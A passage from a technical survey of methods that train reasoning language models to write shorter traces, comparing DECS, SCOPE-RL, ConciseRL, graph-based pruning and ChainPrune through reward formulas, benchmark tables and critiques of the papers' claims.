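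These results fit the claim that too many easy problems harm the reasoner. They also show that the token-level reward does not prevent this harm by itself, even though it is designed to preserve the necessary steps. As with LC-R1, the harm may come from dropping checks that would have corrected a wrong first answer.

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, although Jiang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each for their main results. They also used it to choose the coefficient, even though it is one of their seven test benchmarks, which may slightly inflate their result on it.

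### Results of DECS

Jiang and colleagues trained the models on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, GPQA science questions and LiveCodeBench programming problems. The table gives averages over all seven benchmarks. For the two distilled models, it also includes results from ordinary GRPO training with no reward for brevity.

| Reasoner | Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
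|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 45.2% | 9,340 |
| | GRPO | 49.2% | 6,814 |
| | DECS | 47.8% | 4,000 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 61.6% | 7,857 |
| | GRPO | 63.9% | 6,929 |
| | DECS | 62.5% | 3,968 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 68.4% | 9,104 |
| | DECS | 69.7% | 4,115 |

DECS reduced length by 57% for the smallest model, 49.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 55% for Qwen3-4B, compared with the original models. Accuracy rose in all three cases. The conference slides *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Scheduling* (2026) call this a "free lunch".

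Ordinary GRPO also raised accuracy, and it shortened the traces by 27% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. DECS used 41% and 43% fewer tokens than GRPO, but its accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower for both models. The accuracy gain therefore probably comes from the additional reinforcement learning, and DECS gives up part of it for shorter traces. Many users would accept that tradeoff.

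The tests' output limit of 16,384 tokens also helps DECS. Before DECS training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 12,202 tokens on the 2024 AIME, so many of its traces must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter DECS model performed about as well as the original while still writing far less.

Training also shortened outputs in subjects outside the training data, more for science than for programming. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model's output shrank by 56% and its accuracy rose from 46.5% to 49.3%. On LiveCodeBench, the output shrank by 34% and accuracy rose from 46.0% to 48.1%. After training, the necessary prefix made up more than 90% of the thinking at every difficulty level in MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME.

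Removing either main component from the 1.5-billion-parameter version made the results worse:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full DECS | 47.8% | 4,000 |
| Without scheduling of easy problems | 46.3% | 4,095 |
| Without the token-level reward | 46.7% | 5,111 |

Scheduling mainly protects accuracy, and the token-level reward shortens the traces most. The version without scheduling apparently leaves the easy problems in the batches, while setting the coefficient to 0 removes them. On the 2024 AIME, the version without scheduling scored 28.8%, and the version with a coefficient of 0 scored 33.0%.

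Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages over the whole batch, changed no benchmark result by more than about 0.6 percentage points. So DECS's success does not seem to depend on GRPO's scaling within groups, to which *DLER* attributes the damage done by length limits.

As with LC-R1, pass@k stayed close to that of the original models. This held for values of k up to 128 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier American competition. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training had not reduced the DECS models' ability to find a solution through repeated attempts. This is compatible with the loss relative to GRPO, since a model can solve the same problems given enough attempts and still be less reliable on a single attempt.

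Jiang and colleagues also tested LC-R1 on the same benchmarks. It averaged 42.9% accuracy and 5,202 tokens with the smaller model, and 60.3% and 4,823 tokens with the larger. With both models, it was less accurate than DECS and its responses were longer. The difference in reward design may not explain the whole gap, because LC-R1's developers trained on 2,500 problems, while DeepScaleR has about 40,000.

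The reproduction by Chen and colleagues suggests that the amount of training matters a lot. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on a quarter of DeepScaleR, with 4 rollouts per problem instead of 16. On six of the seven benchmarks, with every question weighted equally, the model reached 62.1% accuracy and averaged 7,188 tokens. At least one of its 16 answers was correct on 86.1% of the questions.

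With the same weighting, Jiang and colleagues' figures come to about 7,600 tokens for the untrained model and 2,900 after DECS, a 62% reduction. The reproduction shortened the traces by only about 6%. Its 52 training updates were probably too few, since the original run lasted at least 180 steps. The smaller gap between the rewards for necessary and redundant tokens may also have weakened the signal to stop.

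## How does labelling every step by its role shape the reward?

LC-R1 and DECS place one mark in each trace, so they treat everything before the first correct answer alike. SCOPE-RL (July 2026) labels every step by its role, before and after that answer, and combines the labels into one reward per rollout.

Training has two stages, and the first uses no judge. In this stage, hard problems come with a chain of sub-questions whose answers the answer checker can verify, and the reasoner earns partial credit for each unbroken run of correct sub-answers. This partial credit gives the second stage, which uses the judge, more correct traces to compare.

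### From five roles to one number

A rollout with a wrong final answer earns 0. A correct one earns

reward = S × Φ × κ

- S is the share of steps that the judge labels useful.
- Φ is the penalty product, (1 − 0.05m) × (1 − 0.20d) × (1 − 0.25v) × (1 − 0.40e), where m, d, v and e are the shares of mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps.
- κ is the length factor, 1 / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)), where N is the number of steps.

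The logarithm makes the length factor fall slowly as steps are added. Going from 20 steps to 40 lowers it from 0.396 to 0.350, or 12%, whereas dividing by the number of steps would halve the reward. The factor counts steps, not tokens, so a 300-token step lowers it no more than a 30-token step.

Suppose a correct trace has 20 steps, of which 12 are useful, 4 mechanical, 3 redundant and 1 a reversion. The table shows the rewards for this trace and two shorter versions that reach the same answer. The last column gives each trace's advantage if these three were the only rollouts in a group.

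| Trace | S | Φ | κ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps | 0.60 | 0.948 | 0.396 | 0.23 | −1.12 |
| Without the redundant and reversion steps | 0.75 | 0.988 | 0.414 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Without the mechanical steps too | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.438 | 0.44 | +1.31 |

The second version contains the ideas and the calculations that carry them out, with no waste. Its advantage is still slightly negative because a rollout that skips the calculations scores higher.

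### The hidden price of arithmetic

Removing only the four mechanical steps from the original trace raises the reward from 0.226 to 0.294, while removing only the four wasted steps raises it to 0.306. Leaving out arithmetic therefore raises the reward nearly as much as leaving out repetition and needless doubt. The stated penalty on mechanical steps is the smallest of the four, at 0.05, and setting it to zero would still leave about 97% of the gain from removing them.

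The pressure comes from S, because a mechanical step adds to the number of steps but not to the number of useful ones, just as a redundant step does. For the same reason, the choice among the four lower roles barely affects the reward. If the judge relabeled the reversion in the example as an error, the reward would fall from 0.226 to 0.224, and if it relabeled it as mechanical, the reward would rise to 0.228. Relabeling it as useful would raise the reward to 0.247. Although the weights differ by a factor of eight, the reward depends mostly on whether a step is labeled useful, which is the distinction the human experts checked.

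For a capable reasoner, most of the steps that lower the reward are mechanical. When Liu and colleagues had their evaluation judge label traces from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, 63.6% of the steps were useful, 6.9% redundant, 0.6% reversions and 0.6% errors. The remaining 28% or so were mechanical, more than three-quarters of the steps that lower the reward. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a different set of roles and counted tokens rather than steps. They found that carrying out a chosen method took 34% to 38% of the output of seven reasoning models.

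It is less clear whether a reasoner can do without these steps. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) removed steps with low entropy, meaning their wording was predictable to the model. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its full accuracy of 74% with 80% of them removed, and fell to between 68% and 70% with 90% removed, depending on what replaced the missing text. Predictable steps are probably often routine. But the model had written the full traces before any steps were removed, so the remaining steps could contain results from the deleted ones.

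Other evidence suggests that traces can be made much shorter without targeting the calculations in them. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. They had GPT-5.5 label the role of each segment in a trace, then looked for the experts that were most active in each role. They raised or lowered the router's scores for these experts and used separate development problems to choose the best edit for each model and benchmark. Every edit they chose targeted planning, reflection or restatement, rather than the execution of a calculation. The edits cut token use by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Much of what Wang and colleagues call planning would count as useful in SCOPE-RL, which lists choosing a strategy as an example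 of a useful step.

### Why the reward multiplies its terms

Liu and colleagues multiply the three terms so that brevity cannot make up for poor reasoning. If the reward were S + κ, a correct answer after a single mechanical step would earn 0 + 0.74 = 0.74. A 40-step trace with 15 useful steps would earn 0.375 + 0.350 = 0.725, slightly less. Multiplying the terms gives the first trace 0 and the second about 0.13.

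Each penalty weight is below 1, so no single kind of bad step can reduce the reward to zero, but S can. If the problem is to multiply 17 by 24, every step of a good solution is mechanical, so a correct trace earns the same reward as a wrong one. *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images as well as text, avoids this. Its reward includes 0.25 for a correct answer and adds a process term only if the answer is correct, so a correct answer with worthless steps still earns more than a wrong one.

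According to Liu and colleagues, shortening a trace helps only if the share of useful steps doesn't fall. This is true of typical traces. In a 20-step trace where every step is either useful or mechanical, dropping one useful step lowers the reward if fewer than about 85% of the steps are useful, and raises it if more are. The trained models average around 65%, so dropping a useful step usually lowers their reward. If every step in a trace is useful, any deletion raises the reward as long as the answer stays right.

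Experiments that add rewards together show why a designer might not rely on weights to balance them. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of AIME answers that exceeded the limit, and the share changed clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

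They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, which is equivalent to multiplying it by correctness. With ordinary GRPO, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 2% to 29%. Accuracy on the four other mathematics benchmarks stayed level or fell by about a point. The gains were larger with *GDPO*, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them. In that case, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%.

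### What the correctness gate prevents

The gate gives every wrong rollout the same reward, so the reasoner gains nothing by making a wrong answer shorter or tidier. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when length does affect the reward for wrong answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with many versions of a length reward and watched for collapse, a sharp and lasting fall in both length and accuracy. All eight versions that applied a sliding length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that left wrong answers alone or used a simple threshold. Even a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.8% to 65.8%.

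The proposed explanation for the collapse is that GRPO keeps making wrong answers shorter until the reasoner hardly reasons at all. The evidence for the collapse is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because the formula as printed for some of the collapsed versions penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which should make wrong answers longer.

The one collapse in the second group is more relevant to SCOPE-RL, because the reward there also favored brevity only in correct answers. The two runs with that reward differed only in random seed, but one ended at 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens and the other at 59.6% and 591 tokens. This gate removes one cause of collapse, but the reasoner can still shorten its correct answers too far.

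In SCOPE-RL, a wrong rollout can never outrank a correct one, but the gate does not ensure that training reinforces every correct answer. If a wrong rollout joins the three in the example, the average reward drops to 0.24. The reward for the wordy 20-step trace is still slightly lower, so the trace gets an advantage of −0.11 although its answer is right. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that this can happen whenever GRPO combines correctness with other rewards.

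### Learning from groups that are entirely correct

The judge's labels can provide a signal even when every rollout is correct and the answer check alone provides none. Liu and colleagues work out how much their rewards vary within a group. If a share p of the group is correct, and the rewards of the correct rollouts have mean μ and variance ν, the variance of the whole group is

pν + p(1 − p)μ²

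The second part comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, so it is zero when p = 1. The first part then equals ν, and the group still provides a training signal as long as the correct traces differ in their labels or their number of steps. If p = 0, both parts are zero, so the model learns nothing in the second stage from problems where every rollout fails. This is why the other stage comes first.

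In an all-correct group, the judge's mistakes also affect the reward differences, and GRPO enlarges them. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good and should all receive 0.226, but the judge wrongly labels the reversion in one of them as useful, which raises its reward to 0.247. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38 each. In practice the rollouts differ in many ways, so a single label rarely has so much influence.

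### What the judged stage added

Liu and colleagues ran the two stages in order on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 2,400 problems from each of two collections, DAPO-Math and Big-Math. They repeated the DAPO-Math run with GSPO, an alternative to GRPO, and with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The table compares each model after the first stage and after the judged stage. Accuracy is averaged over GPQA, MATH-500, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

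| Run | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, DAPO-Math | 65.9% → 66.4% | 60.7% → 64.5% | 6,948 → 5,815 | −16% |
| 8B, Big-Math | 62.4% → 64.8% | 61.9% → 66.5% | 6,245 → 5,994 | −4% |
| 8B, DAPO-Math, GSPO | 66.0% → 66.9% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 7,460 → 5,836 | −22% |
| 0.6B, DAPO-Math | 30.4% → 32.1% | 55.2% → 58.4% | 9,367 → 7,852 | −16% |

The paper's headline figures compare the two stages combined with ordinary GRPO. The largest gains were on Big-Math, where accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points and tokens fell by 27%. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first stage, before the judge was involved. That stage accounts for 8.8 of the 11.2 points gained on Big-Math and 10.1 of the 10.6 gained on DAPO-Math. On Big-Math it also made nearly all of the cut in length, from 8,228 tokens to 6,245, which left the judged stage less to remove. On DAPO-Math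 the first stage did not shorten the output, so the whole saving came from the second.

The best evidence for the judged stage is that it shortened the traces by 4% to 22% in all four runs without lowering average accuracy. The gains in accuracy are harder to credit to the judge. On DAPO-Math, most of the half-point rise in average accuracy comes from three more correct answers among 198 GPQA questions, each of which the model attempted once. On Big-Math, both AIME scores rose by about 5 points, but MATH-500 fell by 2.

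The second stage also doubled the limit on response length, from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, and gave the model more training. Either change could raise accuracy by itself, and DeepSeek saw accuracy rise when it raised its own limit. Isolating the judge's contribution would require continuing ordinary GRPO from the end of the first stage under the higher limit, and none of the comparisons does this.

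### Removing one part at a time

Liu and colleagues also tried simpler alternatives and versions of the reward with one term missing, using the 8-billion-parameter model on DAPO-Math. Every model in the table except the one in the last row starts from the same first-stage model.

| Version | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 65.9% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
| Full reward | 66.4% | 64.5% | 5,815 |
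| One holistic score from the judge | 64.0% | 64.1% | 7,277 |
| Penalty for overlong output, no judge | 59.8% | 59.0% | 6,424 |
| Prompt asking for brevity, no further training | 62.5% | 58.7% | 4,115 |
| Without the useful share, S | 58.8% | 58.8% | 4,281 |
| Without the penalty product, Φ | 60.9% | 61.0% | 5,328 |
| Without the length factor, κ | 63.3% | 62.4% | 7,882 |
| Both stages' rewards mixed from the start | 61.0% | 65.9% | 6,518 |

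The terms mostly behave as the formula predicts. Without S, the remaining reward mainly favors brevity, since a correct trace of one useful step would earn 0.74 and the 12-step trace in the example only 0.44. Removing S shortened the output by 38% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Without κ, the traces grew longer than they had been before the judged stage, so the step labels evidently do not shorten traces by themselves.

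A single holistic score comes with no count of steps, so the holistic reward presumably had no length factor, which may explain its longer traces. It did slightly better on all three measures than the step labels did without that factor. The full reward's advantage may therefore come from combining the labels with a mild length penalty. Multiplying the holistic score by a similar penalty would make the comparison fairer.

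Leaving out the penalty product Φ lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, which is puzzling because Φ lowers the reward by only 5% in the worked example. GRPO might amplify small differences in Φ when the rollouts have similar shares of useful steps, or the runs may simply vary a lot. The two runs by Lee and colleagues that differed only in their seed ended 25 points apart, though this is an extreme case because one of them collapsed. Liu and colleagues report one result per version and did not tune the four weights or the coefficient in the length factor, so the ranking of the weaker versions is unreliable.

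Among the alternatives to the full reward, prompting is the hardest to dismiss. Telling the first-stage model to answer as concisely as possible and focus on the key steps cut the output by 41%, but lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and the share of useful steps by 2 points. The judged stage, trained with the full reward, shortened the output far less but kept the accuracy.

Mixing the two rewards from the start gave the highest share of useful steps but much lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoner has to learn to solve the problems before a judge starts refining its solutions.

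### What mathematicians preferred

The share of useful steps depends on the judge model's labels, so Liu and colleagues also had three mathematicians with doctoral-level training compare 200 pairs of traces. Each pair had one trace from the model trained with ordinary GRPO and one from SCOPE-RL, both with the correct answer. The majority decided each comparison.

| Quality | Preferred SCOPE-RL | Preferred GRPO |
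|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 144 | 56 |
| Lack of repetition | 138 | 62 |
| Clarity | 131 | 69 |
| Logical coherence | 119 | 81 |
| Overall | 141 | 59 |

The preference for SCOPE-RL is strongest for conciseness and weakest for coherence, where it won just under 60% of the pairs. The weaker coherence result fits a reward that removes steps, some of which helped to connect the argument. SCOPE-RL still won a clear majority on coherence, so the shorter traces do not seem to have become harder to follow.

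However, the comparison covers both stages of training. The first-stage model already had a higher share of useful steps than the GRPO model (60.7% against 56.8% on DAPO-Math), and the mathematicians never saw the first-stage model's traces. It is therefore unknown how much of their preference is due to the judge.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

LC-R1 and DECS shortened traces with little change in pass@k. SCOPE-RL did worse on pass@k. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

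| Competition | Ordinary GRPO | First stage only | After the judged stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| AIME 2025-I (15 problems) | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| AIME 2025-II (15 problems) | 13 | 14 | 13 |

Liu and colleagues point to the drop on AIME 2025-I, from 87% under ordinary GRPO to 80%. The first-stage model is a fairer baseline for the judge's effect, and compared with it the score fell from 93% to 80%, with a smaller fall on AIME 2025-II. A difference of three problems out of 60 is weak evidence, and with 8 or 16 attempts the final model did as well as the first-stage one or better. But a loss is plausible, because when one style of correct solution earns more reward, training shifts probability towards that style and away from unusual routes that occasionally solve a hard problem. The researchers recommend the model from before the judged stage for uses that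 draw a very large number of samples.

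## What other ways are there to train on a judge's verdicts?

LC-R1, DECS and SCOPE-RL all use a judge to locate or label parts of a trace during reinforcement learning. Some researchers instead have the judge give only one score for the whole trace. Others use verdicts before training to shorten or rank the examples the reasoner will learn from.

### One conciseness score per trace

*ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 mini to rate the conciseness of each trace from 1 to 10. The judge receives only the trace, not the problem or the reference answer. It is instructed to ignore whether the answer is right, to give low ratings for repetition and vagueness, and not to reward a trace that merely states an answer. The score C is the rating divided by 10.

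Dumitru and colleagues tested two rewards based on a conciseness score, C. The gated reward is C for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The "Separated" reward encourages conciseness even when the answer is wrong. Its published formula contains only C, but they write that this version also rewarded accuracy.

Training compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Suppose three correct rollouts get ratings of 8, 5 and 2, and a fourth is wrong. The gated rewards are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the advantages are +0.57, +0.17, −0.23 and −0.50. Training makes the wordiest correct rollout less likely, but it discourages the wrong one more. Unlike GRPO, this method does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in ratings has only a small effect.

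If all four rollouts were wrong, the gated reward would have no effect, while the Separated reward would still be higher for the more concise ones. This may explain why the Separated version shortened traces further but did worse on hard problems. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test problems | Before training | Gated | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
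| MATH-500, easiest level | 88.4%, 3,686 tokens | 95.3%, 266 tokens | 95.3%, 118 tokens |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 50.0%, 16,157 tokens | 57.5%, 8,029 tokens | 47.8%, 4,431 tokens |
| Average of five benchmarks | 45.3%, 14,195 tokens | 49.3%, 4,992 tokens | 44.0%, 2,260 tokens |

The paper's abstract reports 7.5 points more accuracy on the hardest problems and up to 3.6 times fewer tokens, but these results come from different models. The gated version gained the 7.5 points with half the tokens, and the Separated version used 3.6 times fewer tokens but lost 2 points. On the easiest level, the 7-point gain comes from three of 43 problems.

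Dumitru and colleagues also trained the gated version with other judges:

| Judge | Average accuracy | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.5% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.3% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49.7% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.3% | 95% |

The paper describes the reward as free of hyperparameters, or settings that researchers have to tune. But the average length ranged from 12% to 95% of the original depending on the judge, so the choice of judge is effectively a hyperparameter. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, answers to grade-school problems nearly doubled in length, probably because its ratings were too noisy to learn from. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened traces the most, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, fell from 25.8% to 18.9%.

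### Distilling the scores into a small model

ConciseRL requires paying an outside company for every rating. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained their own small judge. They took mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a concise and a redundant version of each solution. A second 72-billion-parameter model scored these versions from 0.1 to 1 for repetition, irrelevant steps and wordiness. The researchers kept only concise versions with high scores and redundant versions with low ones, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the resulting 65,878 examples.

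This filter leaves clear-cut training examples but removes those in the middle of the scale. During reinforcement learning, the small judge has to compare rollouts from the same reasoner, and these probably differ from each other much less than the examples it learned from.

The reward for a rollout is

reward = R × [1 + α × c × (s + d)]

- R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- c is the conciseness score.
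- α is a fixed weight, set to 1 for the main experiment.
- s falls from 1 to about 0.37 over the course of training.
- d is e raised to the share of the group that is correct, so it ranges from 1 to about 2.72.

The purpose of d is to press harder for conciseness on easy problems, but with GRPO it has no such effect when every rollout is correct. All the rewards then have the form 1 + k × c, with the same k, and GRPO's scaling cancels k, so the advantages depend only on the conciseness scores and not on α, s or d.

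These settings do affect the advantages in mixed groups, but only slightly. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their advantages are +1.48 and +0.35 at the start of training, and +1.44 and +0.42 by the end, when s has fallen to 0.37. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that validation accuracy dropped by 3.9% when they kept s from falling. The largest drop, 9.8%, came from replacing the correctness gate with a weighted sum.

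They also present two propositions in support of the reward. Proposition 1 states that adding the conciseness score makes training updates less variable, provided that correct answers tend to be more concise. The proof treats the variance as

V₀ + a²C₁/N + 2aC₂ × Cov(R, c)

where V₀ is the variance without the conciseness score, a is the weight on that score, and the other quantities are positive. The proof finds the lowest variance at a negative value of a, which would mean penalizing conciseness. Training uses a positive weight, and both added terms are then positive, so this formula predicts more variance.

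Proposition 2, which states that training converges with better constants, also fails because it relies on Proposition 1 for the lower variance. Its last step also assumes that a lower upper bound for the new objective must lie below the old objective's actual value, which does not follow. The only evidence for the reward is therefore experimental.

On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 42.5%, compared with 39.3% for ordinary GRPO, and average trace length fell from 745 tokens to 597. The "8.1% accuracy improvement" in the abstract is the relative size of this 3.2-point gain. The gain comes entirely from AMC problems (42.5% to 55.0%) and GPQA (29.8% to 36.9%). Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.5 on OlympiadBench, which have far more questions. The traces were already short, so these results are weak evidence about models that write 10,000 tokens.

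### Efficiency as one of several scores

A judge can also score different qualities separately. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) used a frozen 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to score valid reasoning, verification, clarity and efficiency. For each quality, the judge subtracts a penalty of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 from a perfect score of 1. Its instructions set the efficiency penalty at 0.3 or more if abandoned approaches take up more than about a third of the reasoning, and at 0.7 or more if they take up most of it.

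Because the Gemma judge scores verification and efficiency separately, it can treat checking differently from Wang and colleagues' judge, whose instructions give low scores for "additional confirmation or verification". It rewards a check by an independent method under verification, but counts repeating the whole derivation as waste under efficiency.

Jang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere in several ways, and tested it on problems from three mathematics competitions.

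| Training | Accuracy | Judge's efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 0.64 |
| Efficiency score only | 62.9% | 0.78 |
| Correctness, average judge score and length score, without a gate | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| The same three rewards, with a correctness gate | 73.4% | 0.69 |
| Distillation from four specialists | 74.8% | 0.64 |

Training on the judge's efficiency score alone raised that score but lowered accuracy by 8 points. The judge's scores for valid reasoning and verification also fell. Combining three rewards without a gate did even more damage, and average length fell from 16,300 tokens to 6,200. With a gate, the same three rewards raised accuracy and efficiency. The runs with and without a gate also scaled their rewards differently, so the gate may not explain the whole difference.

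The method in the last row uses scores for whole rollouts to choose a training target for every token. Jang and colleagues first trained four specialist models, for valid reasoning, verification, efficiency and short length. A new student model then wrote rollouts, and the method checked each one for a correct answer, valid reasoning, verification, efficiency and length, in that order. The specialist for the first test that a rollout failed supplied its own next-token probabilities at every position as the training target. The method also removed any part of this target that worked against a higher-priority specialist.

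The student became more accurate, but its efficiency score did not improve. A rollout has to pass three other tests before the efficiency specialist can correct it, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that specialists late in the order may get few rollouts. When they assigned rollouts to specialists at random, efficiency rose to about 0.72 but accuracy fell to about 69%.

### Choosing among finished attempts

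A judge's score can be useful even without training a model on it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) studied software agents, which fix bugs by running commands and editing code. Their judge scored each attempt from 0 to 10, giving high scores to agents that kept reasoning internally when they should have acted and looked at the results.

OpenAI's o1 model, set to low reasoning effort, fixed 21.0% of the bugs in a standard benchmark. Running it twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score raised this to 27.3%. One high-effort run fixed 29.1% but cost $1,400, compared with $800 for the two low-effort runs. Selecting attempts this way doesn't change the model, so users pay for the extra attempts every time. Training on the selected attempts could make the improvement permanent, and several methods for shortening mathematical reasoning work this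 way.

### Pruning traces with a graph

*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to edit traces before training. A program cuts each trace at words such as "Wait", "Maybe" and "Therefore". A language model, qwen-turbo, then reads the pieces in order and builds a graph. It either merges each piece into an existing node or creates a new one. It also labels each node as progress or review and links it to the earlier nodes it depends on.

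Two fixed rules then delete review nodes:

- A review node goes if fewer than two later nodes depend on it, directly or indirectly.
- A review node also goes if it lies in the last tenth of the graph's depth.

Suppose a trace sets up an equation, solves it, checks the solution, uses the solution to find the answer, and checks the answer. If nothing depends on the first check, the first rule removes it. The second rule removes the last check because it comes so late. An early check that exposes a mistake would usually survive, because the corrected steps depend on it. But the second rule would remove a late check even if it had corrected the answer.

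Pruning 3,335 traces reduced the average number of nodes from 27.8 to 15.6 and the average length from 6,468 to 4,439 tokens. Human checkers examined 100 nodes and found that about 10% of those labeled as review were mislabeled. Pruning removed about 12 nodes labeled as review per trace, so if the same error rate applies to them, roughly one deleted node per trace was not a review node.

Another test supports this estimate. Yuan and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write final answers from 1,000 traces. The model was right 98.95% of the time with full traces, 93.70% with pruned ones, and 73.60% with traces cut to the same length regardless of content. Pruning with the graph therefore preserves accuracy much better than cutting regardless of content, but it still removes some reasoning that the model needed.

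The training has three stages. The reasoner first learns to imitate the pruned traces. It then learns from preference pairs, each with two correct traces for the same problem, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The preferred trace has the lower value of

share of review nodes + length / average length for the problem

Suppose the average trace has 5,000 tokens. A 4,000-token trace with 50% review nodes gets a value of 1.3 (0.8 + 0.5), and a 6,000-token trace with 30% review nodes gets 1.5 (1.2 + 0.3). The shorter trace ranks higher even though it has a larger share of review nodes. The last stage trains the reasoner using GRPO with a length penalty on correct answers, and it doesn't use a judge.

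After all three stages, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner wrote 43% fewer tokens on five mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 36% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.9%, although it fell by 4 points on the 2024 AIME. The last stage alone could produce much of the reduction in tokens, so these results do not show how much the judge contributed.

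### Shorter text with the same redundancy

Researchers often build preference pairs with the shortest correct trace as the preferred one. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can produce "pseudo-conciseness", in which the text has fewer tokens but the reasoning is split into many small steps. Among correct traces for the same problem, the one with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps only 34% of the time.

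In one example, two traces compute the sum 147 + 264 + 189 + 200. The first takes 242 tokens and 13 steps, and the second takes 348 tokens and 6 steps. The first mostly does arithmetic, but half of the steps in the second just check an answer it has already reached. Steps here are blocks of text separated by blank lines, so a trace with fewer steps is not necessarily less redundant.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the shortest correct traces, which cut its average output on MATH-500 by 41%. Three judge models, voting by majority, found only 26% fewer redundant steps. ChainPrune cut output by a similar 43%, but the judges found 66% fewer redundant steps. The shorter text from ordinary fine-tuning evidently still contained much of the original redundancy.

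ChainPrune builds its training data without using a language model as a judge. It samples 16 traces for each of 9,967 problems and uses embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, to find steps with nearly the same meaning. It merges two steps only if swapping one for the other does not increase the model's uncertainty about the text. The merged traces form a tree, whose branches can combine the opening of one trace with the ending of another. For example, if one trace takes 10 steps to reach an intermediate result and 30 more to finish, and another takes 25 steps to reach the same result and 8 more to finish, the combined trace takes 18 steps.

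The preferred trace is the correct one that is shortest in both tokens and steps. If no trace is shortest in both, the method chooses the one with the fewest tokens. Rejected traces are either wrong and longer, or correct but much longer, with at least 5 more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens.

Pan and colleagues also found a problem with training on such pairs. For each pair, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

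Here Δ is the logarithm of how much more likely a trace has become since the start of training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two traces' Δ values, so it can improve while both traces become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Pan and colleagues saw both probabilities fall, and to prevent this they added a term that directly rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred trace.

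This extra term accounts for much of the improvement. When the training pairs preferred the shortest correct trace, adding the term raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.4% to 92.8% and shortened correct answers from 2,777 tokens to 2,373. Training on ChainPrune's pairs with the same term gave 93.0% and 2,170 tokens, so the merged traces mainly saved tokens and added little accuracy. Across all benchmarks, ChainPrune reduced tokens by 28% and steps by 27% compared with the original models.

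### Why training on cut traces may not generalize

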